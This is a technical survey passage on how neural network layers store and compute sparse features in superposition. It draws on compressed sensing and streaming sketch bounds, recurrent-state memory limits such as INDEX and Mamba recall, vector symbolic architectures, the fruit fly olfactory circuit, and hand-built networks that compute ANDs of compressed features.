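The difference between k and k² comes from how the terms add up. Each term is typically about 1/√d in size. In the worst case all k terms have the same sign, so the total grows like k/√d, and keeping it below ε takes a width d proportional to k². With random signs the terms partly cancel, so the total grows like √(k/d) and a width proportional to k is enough.

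Take k = 16 active features out of m = 1,000,000, with a tolerance of ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%. The typical-case bound gives

d = (2 × 16/0.25) × ln(2,000,000/0.01) = 128 × 19.11 ≈ 2,400

For the worst-case construction, μ = 0.5/16 = 1/32, and the width is

d = 2 × 32² × (2 ln 1,000,000 + ln 100) = 2,048 × 32.24 ≈ 66,000

In the typical-case calculation, the 1% is the chance that a given input has at least one bad reading among the million. In the worst-case calculation, it is the chance of drawing a set of directions whose overlaps are not all small enough.

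With 32 active features, the two widths become about 4,900 and 264,000. With the original number of active features, increasing the possible features from a million to a billion raises the widths only to about 3,300 and 94,000.

This construction needs 66,000 dimensions to guarantee success, but a better code might need fewer. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no number to compare. Still, random directions need far more than 2,400 dimensions to handle every input. In a random code of that width, if the active features are the 16 whose directions overlap most with that of any given absent feature, each overlap is about 0.09. The absent feature then reads about 1.4, more than a feature that is present. Bringing this one reading below 0.5 would take nearly 20,000 dimensions.

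Inputs this unfavorable are extremely rare if features become active at random. Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each of many combinations of settings, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. Where failures were rare, they occurred about as often as a normal approximation to the interference predicts. The same approximation gives a width of about 2,100 for the case above, so the bound of 2,400 is fairly tight. Reserving half the tolerance for noise in h raises the bound to about 9,800.

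Vompa's theorem fixes the input and varies the directions, whereas a trained network has fixed directions and varying inputs. For random codes this makes little difference. If a random code has at most a 1% chance of failing on any given input, then the share of inputs on which it fails is also at most 1% on average, whatever distribution the inputs come from. But training adjusts the directions to the data, so they are no longer independent of the inputs. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Each then strengthens the reading of the other, which helps when both are present but could produce a false reading of "December" on a text about Christmas in July.

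### Classifying without recovering features

A later layer may need only a weighted sum of many features, for example to decide whether a review is favorable. Calderbank, Jafarpour and Schapire (2009) proved that a linear classifier trained on compressed vectors can do nearly as well as the best one on the original vectors. In *Finding needles in compressed haystacks* (2009), Calderbank and Jafarpour call this compressed learning.

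Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, extended the theorem to more kinds of classifiers and inputs. Let w be the best linear classifier on the original vectors x, whose lengths are at most R. Suppose that A preserves the lengths of differences between inputs up to a relative error of ε, and that there are N labeled examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the classifier trained on the compressed examples has an expected loss of at most

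(loss of w) + C R ‖w‖₂ √(ε + ln(1/δ)/N)

where C depends on the loss function. The proof imagines training a classifier on the original examples first. With the usual penalty on large weights, this classifier is a weighted sum of training examples, so its score on a new input depends only on inner products between inputs. A approximately preserves these. Compressing the classifier with the same matrix therefore gives nearly the same scores, and training directly on the compressed examples must do about as well.

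This procedure never recovers x. *Compressed Sensing for Scalable Robotic Tactile Skins* (2017) points out another advantage over compressed sensing, that the learner need not know the basis in which the data are sparse. Likewise, a later layer in a neural network could learn to use features without any record of their directions.

For sparse inputs, a width of order k log(m/k)/ε² gives A the required property. For a fixed ε, this grows more slowly with k than the k² of Garg and colleagues, even though the readout is linear and the property holds for all sparse inputs at once, because ε measures error relative to the lengths of the vectors. As with random projections, the error in a weighted sum v · x is at most about ε‖v‖₂‖x‖₂. With 16 active features of strength 1, ‖x‖₂ is 4. Looking up one feature uses a v of length 1, so the error can reach 4ε. Keeping it below 0.5 requires ε < 1/8, or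 ε < 1/(2√k) in general, and substituting this into the width formula gives a factor of k² again.

If v instead gives a weight of 1 to each of the 16 active features, the correct score is 16 and the error is at most about 16ε. Relative to the score, that is a quarter of the error in looking up a single feature. Compressed learning therefore needs few dimensions for questions that combine evidence from many features and have a wide margin between yes and no, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to look up one feature in the worst case. The guarantee is also loose. With plenty of training data, the extra loss it allows is proportional to √ε, so halving that loss takes 16 times as many dimensions.

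Arora and colleagues tested the idea on text. Let x list how many times each word in a vocabulary, typically 10,000 to 100,000 words, occurs in a document. If the columns of A are word vectors, Ax is the sum of the document's word vectors. On IMDB movie reviews, a linear classifier reached 88.3% accuracy with the full word counts and 89.2% with 1,600-dimensional sums. On a task that sorts questions by type, it reached 86.8% with the counts and 85.2% with the sums.

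The word vectors in this comparison had been trained on Amazon reviews, so they also contained information about which words are similar. That may explain why the compressed version sometimes did better. Random word vectors contain no such information, so they test the theorem more cleanly. With them, accuracy on the IMDB reviews approached that of the full counts as the dimension increased, as the theorem predicts.

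### What the results assume

| Result | Code | Inputs | Readout | Error measure | Width or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical compressed sensing | Matrix with the restricted isometry property | Every vector with at most k nonzero entries | Basis pursuit (nonlinear) | Exact recovery of the whole vector | Order k log(m/k) is enough |
| Cap implied by Shi and colleagues | Any linear code | Uncorrelated features of equal variance | Linear | Average squared error | Average R² is at most d/m |
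| Garg and colleagues | Random for the upper bound, any linear code for the lower | Every vector with at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1 | Linear; the lower bound also allows a bias and an increasing activation for yes-or-no features | Largest error over all features | Order k² log m is enough; order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |
| Vompa | Random directions on the unit sphere | At most k active features, chosen independently of the directions | Inner product with each feature's own direction | Largest error over all features, with probability 1 − δ | (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) is enough without noise |
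| Compressed learning (Arora and colleagues) | Matrix that preserves distances between inputs | Labeled examples from one distribution | Trained linear classifier | Expected loss, compared with the best classifier on the original vectors | Order k log(m/k)/ε² is enough for k-sparse inputs |

The vector needs about k² dimensions only when a linear readout must recover individual features on every input. About k dimensions are enough if the decoder can be nonlinear or rare failures are acceptable. These results all concern features that the vector already holds, and computing new ones has its own requirements.

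None of the upper bounds describes a code that a network has learned, and learned codes can behave very differently. Trained word vectors cannot have the restricted isometry property, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Yet when Arora and colleagues used basis pursuit to recover the words in real reviews from the sum of their vectors, trained vectors needed only about half as many dimensions as random ones for near-perfect recovery. With 200 dimensions, however, trained vectors did worse than random ones on random collections of words.

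Arora and colleagues explain this by a geometric condition. A decoder restricted to nonnegative word counts succeeds exactly when some hyperplane passes through the vectors of the document's words and has the origin and the vectors of all other words on one side. Words that often occur together have similar vectors after training, which probably makes them easier to separate from the rest of the vocabulary. A trained layer might therefore need fewer than 2,400 dimensions for familiar combinations of 16 features, and more for unfamiliar ones.

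## Where the streaming model fits neural networks and where it does not

A streaming algorithm builds its sketch one update at a time and processes each update only once. Parts of neural networks work similarly. The layers of a transformer add to the residual stream one after another, and a recurrent network processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time while keeping a state of fixed size. Theorems about streams apply to these parts only where the theorems' assumptions hold, and some of those assumptions are very strong.

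### When a linear sketch can replace a streaming algorithm

The best known algorithms for most turnstile problems are linear sketches, and Li and colleagues proved a result that explains why. If a randomized algorithm answers a question about x correctly with probability at least 1 − δ on every turnstile stream, then some linear sketch answers it correctly with probability at least 1 − 7δ and needs at most a logarithmic factor more memory.

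The proof relies on updates that cancel. Adding 1 to an entry and then subtracting 1 leaves x unchanged, but it may leave the algorithm in a different state, because its memory can depend on the history of the stream. A long random series of canceling updates moves the algorithm among the states it can reach without changing x. Since x is the same, the answer should still be correct in any of them. Li and colleagues therefore merge these states into one and draw its answer at random from the answers of the original states. The merged state depends only on x, and each update shifts it by a fixed amount, as in a linear sketch.

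The canceling series has to be long enough for the random walk to settle. *Separations and Equivalences between Turnstile Streaming and Linear Sketching* (Kallaugher and Price, 2021) notes that the original algorithm must therefore handle streams of more than 2^(2^m) updates, where m is the number of entries in x. For ten entries, that is about 10^308 updates. The algorithm must also handle correspondingly large entries in x partway through the stream.

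Without such assumptions, the equivalence can fail badly. Kallaugher and Price study a problem in which a stream adds and removes the edges of a graph, and the algorithm must estimate the number of triangles. The graph has n vertices, each with a bounded number of edges, and a number of triangles proportional to n. If the stream's length is also proportional to n, a streaming algorithm can do this with memory of order log n, while any linear sketch needs at least order n^(1/3).

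They find a similar gap, for a more artificial problem, on streams of any length in which every entry of x is always 0 or 1. Each update then reveals the new value of the entry it changes, because an addition can only take that entry from 0 to 1. A streaming algorithm can use this information when the update arrives, but a linear sketch cannot, because it depends only on the final x.

The theorem also leaves open whether the resulting sketch can be run in small space. For a sketch of s bits, the table that converts sketches into answers may need 2^s bits. Kallaugher and Price give an explicit, small-space construction for deterministic algorithms, but not for randomized ones.

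### Layers as updates

A layer's addition to the residual stream resembles a turnstile update, because it can strengthen some features and weaken others. But even a model with 100 layers makes only a few hundred such additions, too few for the equivalence theorem to apply, so the theorem is not evidence that training pushes a network toward linear sketches. The residual stream is a sum by design, and whether its terms are multiples of feature directions is a separate, empirical question.

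In the streaming model, updates come from outside the sketch, and the usual guarantees cover data fixed before the hash functions are randomly chosen. A neural network layer, however, computes its update from the vector it has just read, including any interference. If interference makes an absent feature appear present, the layer may write further features that depend on it, and nothing in the vector marks them as mistakes.

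### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

A recurrent network is much closer to a streaming algorithm. Mamba is a family of state space models, which are recurrent networks designed to train efficiently. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of its second version as

state_t = α_t · state_(t−1) + γ_t B_t u_t

where u_t is the input at token t, B_t is the direction in which the layer writes it, γ_t sets the strength of the writing, and α_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. After many tokens, the state is the sum of everything the layer has written, with each term multiplied by all the later values of α. For fixed α, γ and B, it is a linear sketch of the inputs in which old items fade. But Mamba-2 computes these quantities from the current token, so the map from text to state is not linear overall.

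Other recurrent layers store pairs of keys and values, such as names and phone numbers. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, compare several of them. In the simplest version, known as linear attention, the state is a matrix S, and storing a value v under a key k adds the matrix vkᵀ. Looking up a query q gives

Sq = (k_1 · q) v_1 + (k_2 · q) v_2 + …

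If q equals k_1 and has length one, the result is v_1 plus interference from every other key that overlaps with k_1. This is again the linear readout of a random projection, with vectors in place of single numbers.

A variant called the delta rule looks up what S holds under the key, subtracts it, and writes the new value v. At full strength, a lookup right afterwards returns exactly v. A turnstile stream also allows deletions, but each deletion has to specify the amount to subtract. The delta rule instead reads that amount from the sketch, so it also subtracts any interference.

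The INDEX problem limits all these designs. Alice has N random bits and sends one message to Bob, who has a number i that Alice does not know and must name her i-th bit. If Bob must be right for every i, the message has to determine all N bits, so it needs at least N bits. If he may be wrong 10% of the time, it still needs at least (1 − H(0.1))N ≈ 0.53N bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

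Alice can produce such a message with a one-pass algorithm. She runs it on her bits and sends Bob the contents of its memory, and Bob continues the run with his question. The memory must therefore grow in proportion to N. The same holds for the state of a recurrent network, whatever its weights, because Alice and Bob can each have a copy of them. A phone book with 1,000 random ten-digit numbers contains about 33,000 bits, so the network's state needs at least that many bits to answer every question about it.

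The count-min sketch is also subject to this bound. Its error can be as large as ε‖x‖₁, so telling 0 from 1 when up to N entries are 1 requires an ε below 1/N and therefore a width proportional to N. Sketches save memory when a few entries are large or approximate answers are acceptable, but neither condition holds for exact lookup in a phone book.

Copying a text is limited in the same way. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, observe that a model with a fixed-size state produces its copy from that state alone, so each state gives only one output. If the state has |S| possible values, the model can copy at most |S| of the D^L strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of size D. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model with this state would practically never copy 2,100 random tokens correctly.

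These are limits on bits, and *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that they do not limit the number of entries in the state if precision is unlimited. One real number could store an entire book in its digits. On actual hardware, each entry has a fixed number of bits, so a limit on bits is also a limit on entries.

### Failures well below the limit

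Fixed-state models do worse than transformers at copying and recall, often even on inputs small enough to fit in their states. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model, although 300 letters carry only about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits. When the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters instead, Mamba learned the task perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer. The transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually as the strings grew.

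The order of the input also affects how much memory a recurrent model needs. If the model reads a document before the question, it has to store everything the question might ask about, but if the question comes first, it needs to keep only the answer. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this with set disjointness, a classical streaming problem in which an algorithm reads a set A followed by a set B and must decide whether they share an element. A one-pass algorithm has to store A to compare it with B, so it needs less memory if the smaller set comes first. If the input appears twice, certain recurrent models need memory proportional only to the size of the smaller set, whatever the order.

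They then repeated the prompts of 16 pretrained recurrent language models. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points over six tasks that require finding information in the prompt. These are the averages for four of the models in their comparison, including a transformer:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Prompt once | Prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 47.8% | 57.8% |
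| Based (recurrent) | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Mamba (recurrent) | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 34.7% | 46.5% |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent) | 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 48.9% | 58.8% |

With the same training data and number of parameters, the transformer did best. It also gained 10 points from the repetition, even though it already had access to the whole prompt. Most of the recurrent models' improvement may therefore have little to do with their limited memory.

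In a more direct test, *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look for, then a phone book. The models could have ignored every entry except the matching one, but their accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Writing the word "target" before the matching entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

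The problem was in the gates, which control how strongly each layer writes a token into its state. For the ten or so tokens of the right phone number, Yarden and colleagues replaced the gate values with those from the run with the "target" label. This raised accuracy almost to that run's level. Increasing the original gate values by a constant factor made accuracy nearly perfect, and reducing them brought it close to zero. A gate depends only on the token's representation at its own layer. Without the label, that representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that the entry matched the name, and the gates took several more to reflect the match. By then, many of the layers whose writing mattered most had already processed the token.

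Boesch and Wee found a training failure in much smaller networks. Layers with a state of 1,024 numbers could learn to recall values from a list of 32 pairs. With four pairs followed by irrelevant tokens, accuracy was 2.1%, about chance, even though the four values amount to only 23 bits. The same architecture reached 100% when training began with short gaps between the pairs and the question and gradually lengthened them. Training succeeded in seven of ten runs with this schedule and in one of ten without it.

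So a network can fail at recall even when its state is not full. The INDEX bound applies to any network that reads its input once, but these networks failed long before they reached that limit because they did not learn what to write to the state or when.

### Features that age

A recurrent network has to keep track of when a feature occurred as well as which one it was. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, studied how small recurrent networks do this. In their linear version, with one input number u_t per step, the state is

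state_t = w_0 u_t + w_1 u_(t−1) + w_2 u_(t−2) + …

where w_s is the direction of an input that arrived s steps ago. The network multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step, which turns w_0 into w_1, w_1 into w_2, and so on. In an ordinary linear sketch, an item keeps the same column forever, and the order of the updates makes no difference. Here each combination of feature and age has its own column, so remembering 75 features for three time steps takes 225 directions.

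The task was to output each input after a delay of r steps. Let b be the readout vector. If inputs are rare and a ReLU follows the readout, the expected error per step is approximately proportional to

(ReLU(b · w_r) − 1)² + the sum over all other ages s of ReLU(b · w_s)²

The first term is small if the network outputs the input at the right time, and the sum is small if it outputs nothing at other times. A direction that points away from b adds nothing to the sum, because the ReLU turns negative readings into zero. Half of the space is free of this interference, so the network can pack the waiting inputs into that half. Two inputs present at once can still add up to a false reading or cancel a true one.

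Networks that also had a ReLU in the recurrence learned this arrangement. They kept each input in the free half until it was due, moved it out, and then sent it to a region where the next ReLU erased it. Fully linear networks could only shrink old inputs gradually while rotating them, so the inputs spiraled toward zero.

Networks stored fewer features when the delay was longer. With no delay, a network with two dimensions stored all five features as a pentagon. With a delay of one step, it stored only the three most important, and with longer delays it eventually kept just one. Sharma and colleagues call this strategy all-or-none, because a feature that the network forgets before its output is due does nothing to reduce the error. They list the small networks, the independence of inputs over time and the simple task as limitations. They also say that treating inputs as rare in time may be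 a strong assumption.

### Where transformers depart from the model

Attention departs most clearly from the streaming model. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every past token in every attention layer, so its memory grows with the length of the text and meets the INDEX bound. Jelassi and colleagues show that, with this memory, two layers are enough to copy long strings. To choose the next token, the model finds an earlier place where the last n tokens occurred and outputs the token that followed them. This fails only if some sequence of n tokens occurs more than once. For n = 5, the chance of any repeat in 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26 is below 300²/26⁵, or 0.8%. Trained transformers behaved similarly and failed to copy strings with long repeated passages.

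Attention does preserve one property of sketches. An attention head adds up vectors from earlier positions, each multiplied by a weight a_j and then by a fixed matrix. If the vector at position j is Wf_j, where f_j lists the strengths of all the features there, the weighted sum is

a_1 W f_1 + a_2 W f_2 + … = W(a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + …)

which is a sketch of the weighted sum of the feature lists. Linear sketches of separate streams can be merged by addition for the same reason. The weights themselves, however, depend nonlinearly on the vectors.

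The sketch comparison therefore fits the single vector at each position better than it fits a transformer's memory as a whole. Lahoti and colleagues note that several recent large models use both kinds of memory, combining fixed-state layers with attention.

Normalization is another difference, because a linear sketch of 2x is always twice the sketch of x, while most transformers rescale the residual stream vector to a standard length before each layer reads it. Suppose k features of strength 1 are active and their directions are almost perpendicular. The vector's length is then about √k, and dividing by it reduces each active feature's reading from 1 to about 1/√k. With 16 active features, the reading for a present feature is 0.25, and a threshold of 0.125 lies halfway between absent and present. With 64, the reading drops to 0.125, which is exactly the threshold. Normalization harms fixed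 thresholds more than comparisons between features, because dividing all readings by the same number does not change which is largest.

The weights also differ from hash functions. A streaming algorithm can regenerate any column of A from a short random seed, but a network has to encode its directions in its weights. Storing a million separate directions in 4,096 dimensions takes about 4 billion numbers, or fewer if the directions share structure. The streaming bounds cover only the memory that depends on the input, so they exclude this storage.

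Training on average loss can also make a network less evenly reliable than a sketch. The count-min sketch has the same error bound for every item, common or rare. A network gains little from storing a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, unless each error on it adds a lot to the loss. The features that Sharma and colleagues' networks dropped show how uneven reliability can be. Trained directions can also do better than random ones on common cases, as the word vectors did. A failure probability from sketching theory is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on a trained network's failure rate.

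### Vector symbolic architectures

Some systems outside deep learning are designed to compute on sketches. Vector symbolic architectures, for example, represent each symbol by a long random vector and combine symbols with a few fixed operations. In one version that Clarkson and colleagues analyze, each entry of a vector is randomly +1 or −1. Adding vectors represents a set, multiplying them entry by entry (called binding) represents a pair, and shifting all the entries by one place marks a position in a sequence.

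For example, the vector color × red + shape × square describes a red square. Multiplying it by color gives red + color × shape × square, because every sign squared is 1. The last term looks like random noise, so "red" is by far the closest match in a list of known symbols. With 16 such pairs summed in a vector of 1,024 entries, the noise is about as large as in the earlier random projection with 16 active features.

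The analysis of random projections assumes independent columns, but color × red and color × square share a factor. Clarkson and colleagues prove that lengths and inner products are still approximately preserved under binding and shifting. They also show that if the sizes of two sets multiply to at most N, a width of order N log(1/δ) is enough to find the exact size of their intersection with probability 1 − δ, by rounding the inner product to the nearest whole number. In the earlier example of two texts with 16 features each, eight of them shared, an error of 0.5, the point at which rounding can fail, is four standard deviations at about 19,000 dimensions but less than one at 1,024.

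A linear recurrent network with a fixed matrix can store a sequence by shifting the current vector and adding the next symbol at each step. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) develops this correspondence. Sharma and colleagues' linear networks have the same form, but their matrix is learned.

*A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes how one vector can store a small program. Its example is a turnstile that a token unlocks and a push locks again. For each of the four combinations of state and action, the designer binds the state, the action and a shifted copy of the next state, then adds the four results. Multiplying the sum by "locked" and "push" and undoing the shift gives "locked" plus noise. The system then looks up the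 closest known symbol and continues with a clean copy, so noise does not build up. This cleanup requires a complete list of symbols, which the designer has. A neural network would need some other way to keep errors from accumulating.

### The fruit fly's sense of smell

The circuit that processes smells in the fruit fly may be a biological example. Signals from about 50 types of odor receptor reach about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which samples around six types, apparently at random. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5% or so, leaving about 100 active cells for each odor. This description rests on anatomy and recordings. In *A Neural Algorithm for a Fundamental Computing Problem*, Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017) interpreted the circuit as a hash function that gives similar odors similar sets of cells. They tested the idea in simulation by using the hash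 function to search collections of images and word vectors for similar items.

Hattori and colleagues (2017) recorded from output neurons that receive signals from Kenyon cells. These neurons responded strongly to a new odor and much less once it became familiar. Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues (2018), in *A Neural Data Structure for Novelty Detection*, modeled this as a Bloom filter with its bits reversed. In the model, all connections from the Kenyon cells to the output neuron start at full strength, and smelling an odor weakens the connections from the cells it activates. The output neuron's response to an odor is the sum of the strengths of the connections from those cells.

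If one exposure reduces a connection to zero, a familiar odor produces no response. An unrelated odor shares about five of its 100 cells with the familiar one, so it still produces 95% of the full response. After ten unrelated odors, the response to an eleventh would be about 60%. Unlike an ordinary Bloom filter, which gives only a yes or no, this sum also reflects how similar an odor is to familiar ones. Connections also recover in the model, so a familiar odor gradually becomes new again.

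*A Neural Theory for Counting Memories* (Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha, 2022) extended the model from novelty to counting. In one version, connections strengthen with each exposure and the output estimates how often an odor has occurred, as in a counting sketch. In another, connections weaken and the output distinguishes only one, two, three and many exposures. The paper argues that the fly has the second version, because the recorded response shrinks over repeated exposures. That shrinking was measured, but the idea that the fly uses it as a count comes from the model.

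## Hand-built networks that compute new features from compressed ones

According to the computation claim, a layer turns one sketch into the next and computes more new features than it has neurons. To show that this is possible, several researchers have given a method for choosing the weights and proved that the resulting network gives the right answers. They also quantify the resources needed to compute features, which are much greater than those needed to store them.

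### Why a sum is not enough

Suppose a layer stores the features "French" (f_1) and "legal text" (f_2), each 0 or 1, and a later layer needs the new feature "French legal text", the AND of the two. A linear readout can only compute a weighted sum of f_1 and f_2 plus a bias. The readout with the smallest worst-case error is (f_1 + f_2)/2 − 1/4, which gives −0.25 when neither feature is present, 0.25 when one is, and 0.75 when both are. The correct values are 0, 0 and 1, so the error is 0.25 in every case.

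A threshold would still compute this single AND correctly. But suppose a later neuron needs the number of true statements among "French and legal" and "German and medical". The sum of the two linear estimates is half the number of active features, minus a half. This is 0.5 for both a French legal text and a French medical text, although the correct counts are 1 and 0.

A single ReLU neuron computes the AND of two binary features exactly, as ReLU(f_1 + f_2 − 1). But with a thousand features, giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons.

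### Computing every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few features are active at once. In the simplest version the inputs are not compressed, so the layer receives one number per feature. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its output is 0 if at most one of its features is active, 1 if two are, and 2 if three are. To read the AND of two features, a later layer averages the outputs of all neurons that read both.

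Take six features, and suppose that four neurons read both feature 1 and feature 2, each along with one other feature.

| Neuron | Reads features | Output if 1, 2 active | If 1, 3 active | If 1, 2, 3 active | If 3, 4 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1, 2, 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
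| Correct AND of 1 and 2 | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Activating feature 3, which is irrelevant to the question, raises the reading from 1 to 1.25 when features 1 and 2 are both active, and from 0 to 0.25 when feature 1 is active without feature 2. A threshold at 0.5 gets all four cases right. It fails if features 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are all active, because then every neuron outputs 1 although feature 2 is absent.

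Neuron A also belongs to the readouts for features 1 and 3 and for features 2 and 3. In the full construction, a neuron reads many features and so belongs to the readouts for a very large number of pairs, which produces the saving.

The averaging resembles the way a sketch pools several hashed cells. Each feature has a random set of neurons, like an item's cells, and errors can only make a reading too high, as in a count-min sketch. However, a pair of features has no assigned cells of its own and uses the neurons that the two features happen to share. Averaging works badly for a count-min sketch because every collision raises the average. Here, each neuron has already applied a ReLU with a bias of −1, so a single stray input has no effect when neither feature of the pair is present. Taking the minimum over the four neurons would also remove the remaining errors in the table, but a neuron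 in the next layer can only compute a weighted sum.

### How wide the layer has to be

In the proof, each neuron connects to each feature with probability p = log² m/√d, where d is the number of neurons. About dp² = log⁴ m neurons then connect to both features in a given pair, and only a fraction p of those also connect to any particular third feature. For a fixed number k of active features, a width of order log⁸ m/ε² keeps every computed AND within ε of its correct value on every input.

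That width grows extremely slowly with m, but it is already enormous when m is a million. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ of a million is about 25 billion in base 2. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion neurons. The formula also leaves out a constant factor, so it gives little indication of the width a real layer would need.

For typical inputs, a direct calculation suggests that a much smaller width than the theorem's is enough. Suppose four of a million features are active, and each of 100,000 neurons reads a random 2% of the features. A pair of features shares about 40 neurons. If one member of the pair is active, the other three active features raise the pair's reading by 0.06 on average. On a random input, the expected number of absent pairs with a reading above 0.5 is less than 0.01. Some unlucky inputs would give worse results, and the theorem's larger width covers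 those too.

This calculation assumes that the layer receives all million features separately. If they arrive as a compressed vector, a neuron can still read a subset of them by using the sum of their directions as its weights, but each feature in the subset adds interference. With 20,000 features per neuron and 100,000 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 4/100,000) = 0.89, almost as large as the signal.

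The layer therefore has to be wider, so that each neuron reads a smaller share of the features and the directions overlap less. For random directions, with p about 1/√d, the interference stays small only if d is at least about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Hänni and colleagues give this width in their abstract. Their theorem for compressed inputs gives a smaller width, of order √m/ε² up to logarithms, but they only sketch the proof. Under either formula, a large enough layer has fewer neurons than input features and makes about m²/2 new features readable.

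### The cost of choosing the outputs

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, by Adler and Shavit, sets a different task. The designer chooses an ordered list of m′ pairs of features, and the network must output the AND of each pair as a new feature, in the same order. The same architecture must work for every such list, with only the weights changing.

Counting gives a lower bound on the layer width d. The same m′ pairs can appear in m′! different orders. Each order is a different function and needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits. That is 18.5 million bits for a million outputs, and it grows roughly as m′ log₂ m′. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

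Allowing mistakes does not much reduce the number of bits a network needs. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, one for each pair, with only that pair active. On most other inputs with two active features, every output may be 0, so a network that always outputs 0 would look accurate. They then keep only orders that differ from one another on enough of the m′ inputs to identify which order a partly wrong network implements. If the network may be wrong on 10% of the inputs, a million outputs still need 14.5 million bits.

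As the number of features grows, the dimensions needed to store them increase much more slowly than the minimum number of neurons needed to compute ANDs of them. With two active features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the typical-case formula from Vompa gives about 306 dimensions for storing a million features and 416 for a billion. If one matrix of 8-bit weights has to encode the whole list of ANDs, the counting argument requires at least 1,520 neurons for a million outputs and nearly 60,000 for a billion.

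A stored feature needs only a direction, which can be chosen at random. For a computed feature, the weights must also record which inputs it depends on and where its result should go. The number of features a layer can store may therefore grow exponentially with d, while the number of specified features it can compute grows no faster than d²/log d. The extra storage capacity may be of little practical use, since an earlier part of the network has to compute most features before a layer can store them.

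Shi and colleagues explain that this bound does not cover the all-pairs layer, because the layer computes one fixed function and its weights need not encode a choice of ANDs. The layer makes m²/2 ANDs readable, for which the bound would otherwise seem to require a width of order m√(log m), far more than √m or m^(2/3). The choice of ANDs enters only through the readout vectors, one for each pair, which are not part of the layer. If a later layer used a million particular ANDs for a million particular purposes, its weights would have to encode which AND served which purpose, and the counting argument would apply to those weights.

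Even when the order of the outputs doesn't matter, an error-free network still needs on the order of m′ log m bits for most lists of m′ pairs, because there are so many ways to choose the pairs. This holds as long as m′ is much smaller than the number of all pairs. The list takes no bits to specify only when it contains every pair.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to handle any list. A trained language model computes one particular function, and a particular list may have a pattern that takes few bits to describe, so the bound may not apply to it. Adler and Shavit suggest getting around this by counting the different functions an architecture would learn from shuffled versions of its training text, but they don't carry out the proof.

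### Routing features to their outputs

Adler and Shavit also build a network whose width, of order √m′ log m′, exceeds their lower bound by a factor of only √(log m′). For a million outputs, that factor is about 4.5 if the constants are equal.

The input is a sketch x = Af, where A is a random matrix of zeros and ones that places each feature in about log m cells. On paper, the layer then works in four steps:

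1. A matrix U estimates every feature by averaging its cells.
2. Each output has its own random set of about log m′ neurons, which the paper calls an output channel. A matrix R sends both of the output's input features to that channel. The neurons there have a bias of −1, so they are active if both features are present.
3. A matrix V averages each channel, which gives an estimate of each AND.
4. A new random matrix A′ compresses these estimates into the next sketch.

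Written as a formula, the new sketch is

x′ = ReLU(A′V · ReLU(RUx − 1))

The network never produces the long lists of estimates in steps 1 and 3, which have m and m′ entries respectively. Instead, the designer multiplies R by U and A′ by V in advance, and both products are d × d matrices. The network can therefore query its sketch and write a new one without giving each feature its own neuron.

Two more ReLU steps then turn every entry below 1/4 into exactly 0 and every entry above 3/4 into exactly 1, which removes the noise completely if it is less than 1/4 in each entry. Randomly drawn matrices may not work, so the designer tests the network on every pair of active features and draws new matrices if any test fails. The finished network makes no errors on inputs with up to two active features.

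Output channels work only for features that few outputs use. With a million outputs and a width of 20,000 (taking the constant in the formula to be 1), a feature that appears in 32 outputs reaches about 640 neurons. Two such features share about 20 neurons by chance, an overlap the averaging can tolerate. A feature that appears in 1,000 outputs would reach most of the layer. Adler and Shavit therefore handle features in more than about m′^(1/4) outputs with the method of the all-pairs layer, which gives each feature one random set of neurons for all its uses. There can't be many such features, since each appears in so many of the outputs. Pairs that combine a heavily used feature with a lightly used one need a third, more complicated method.

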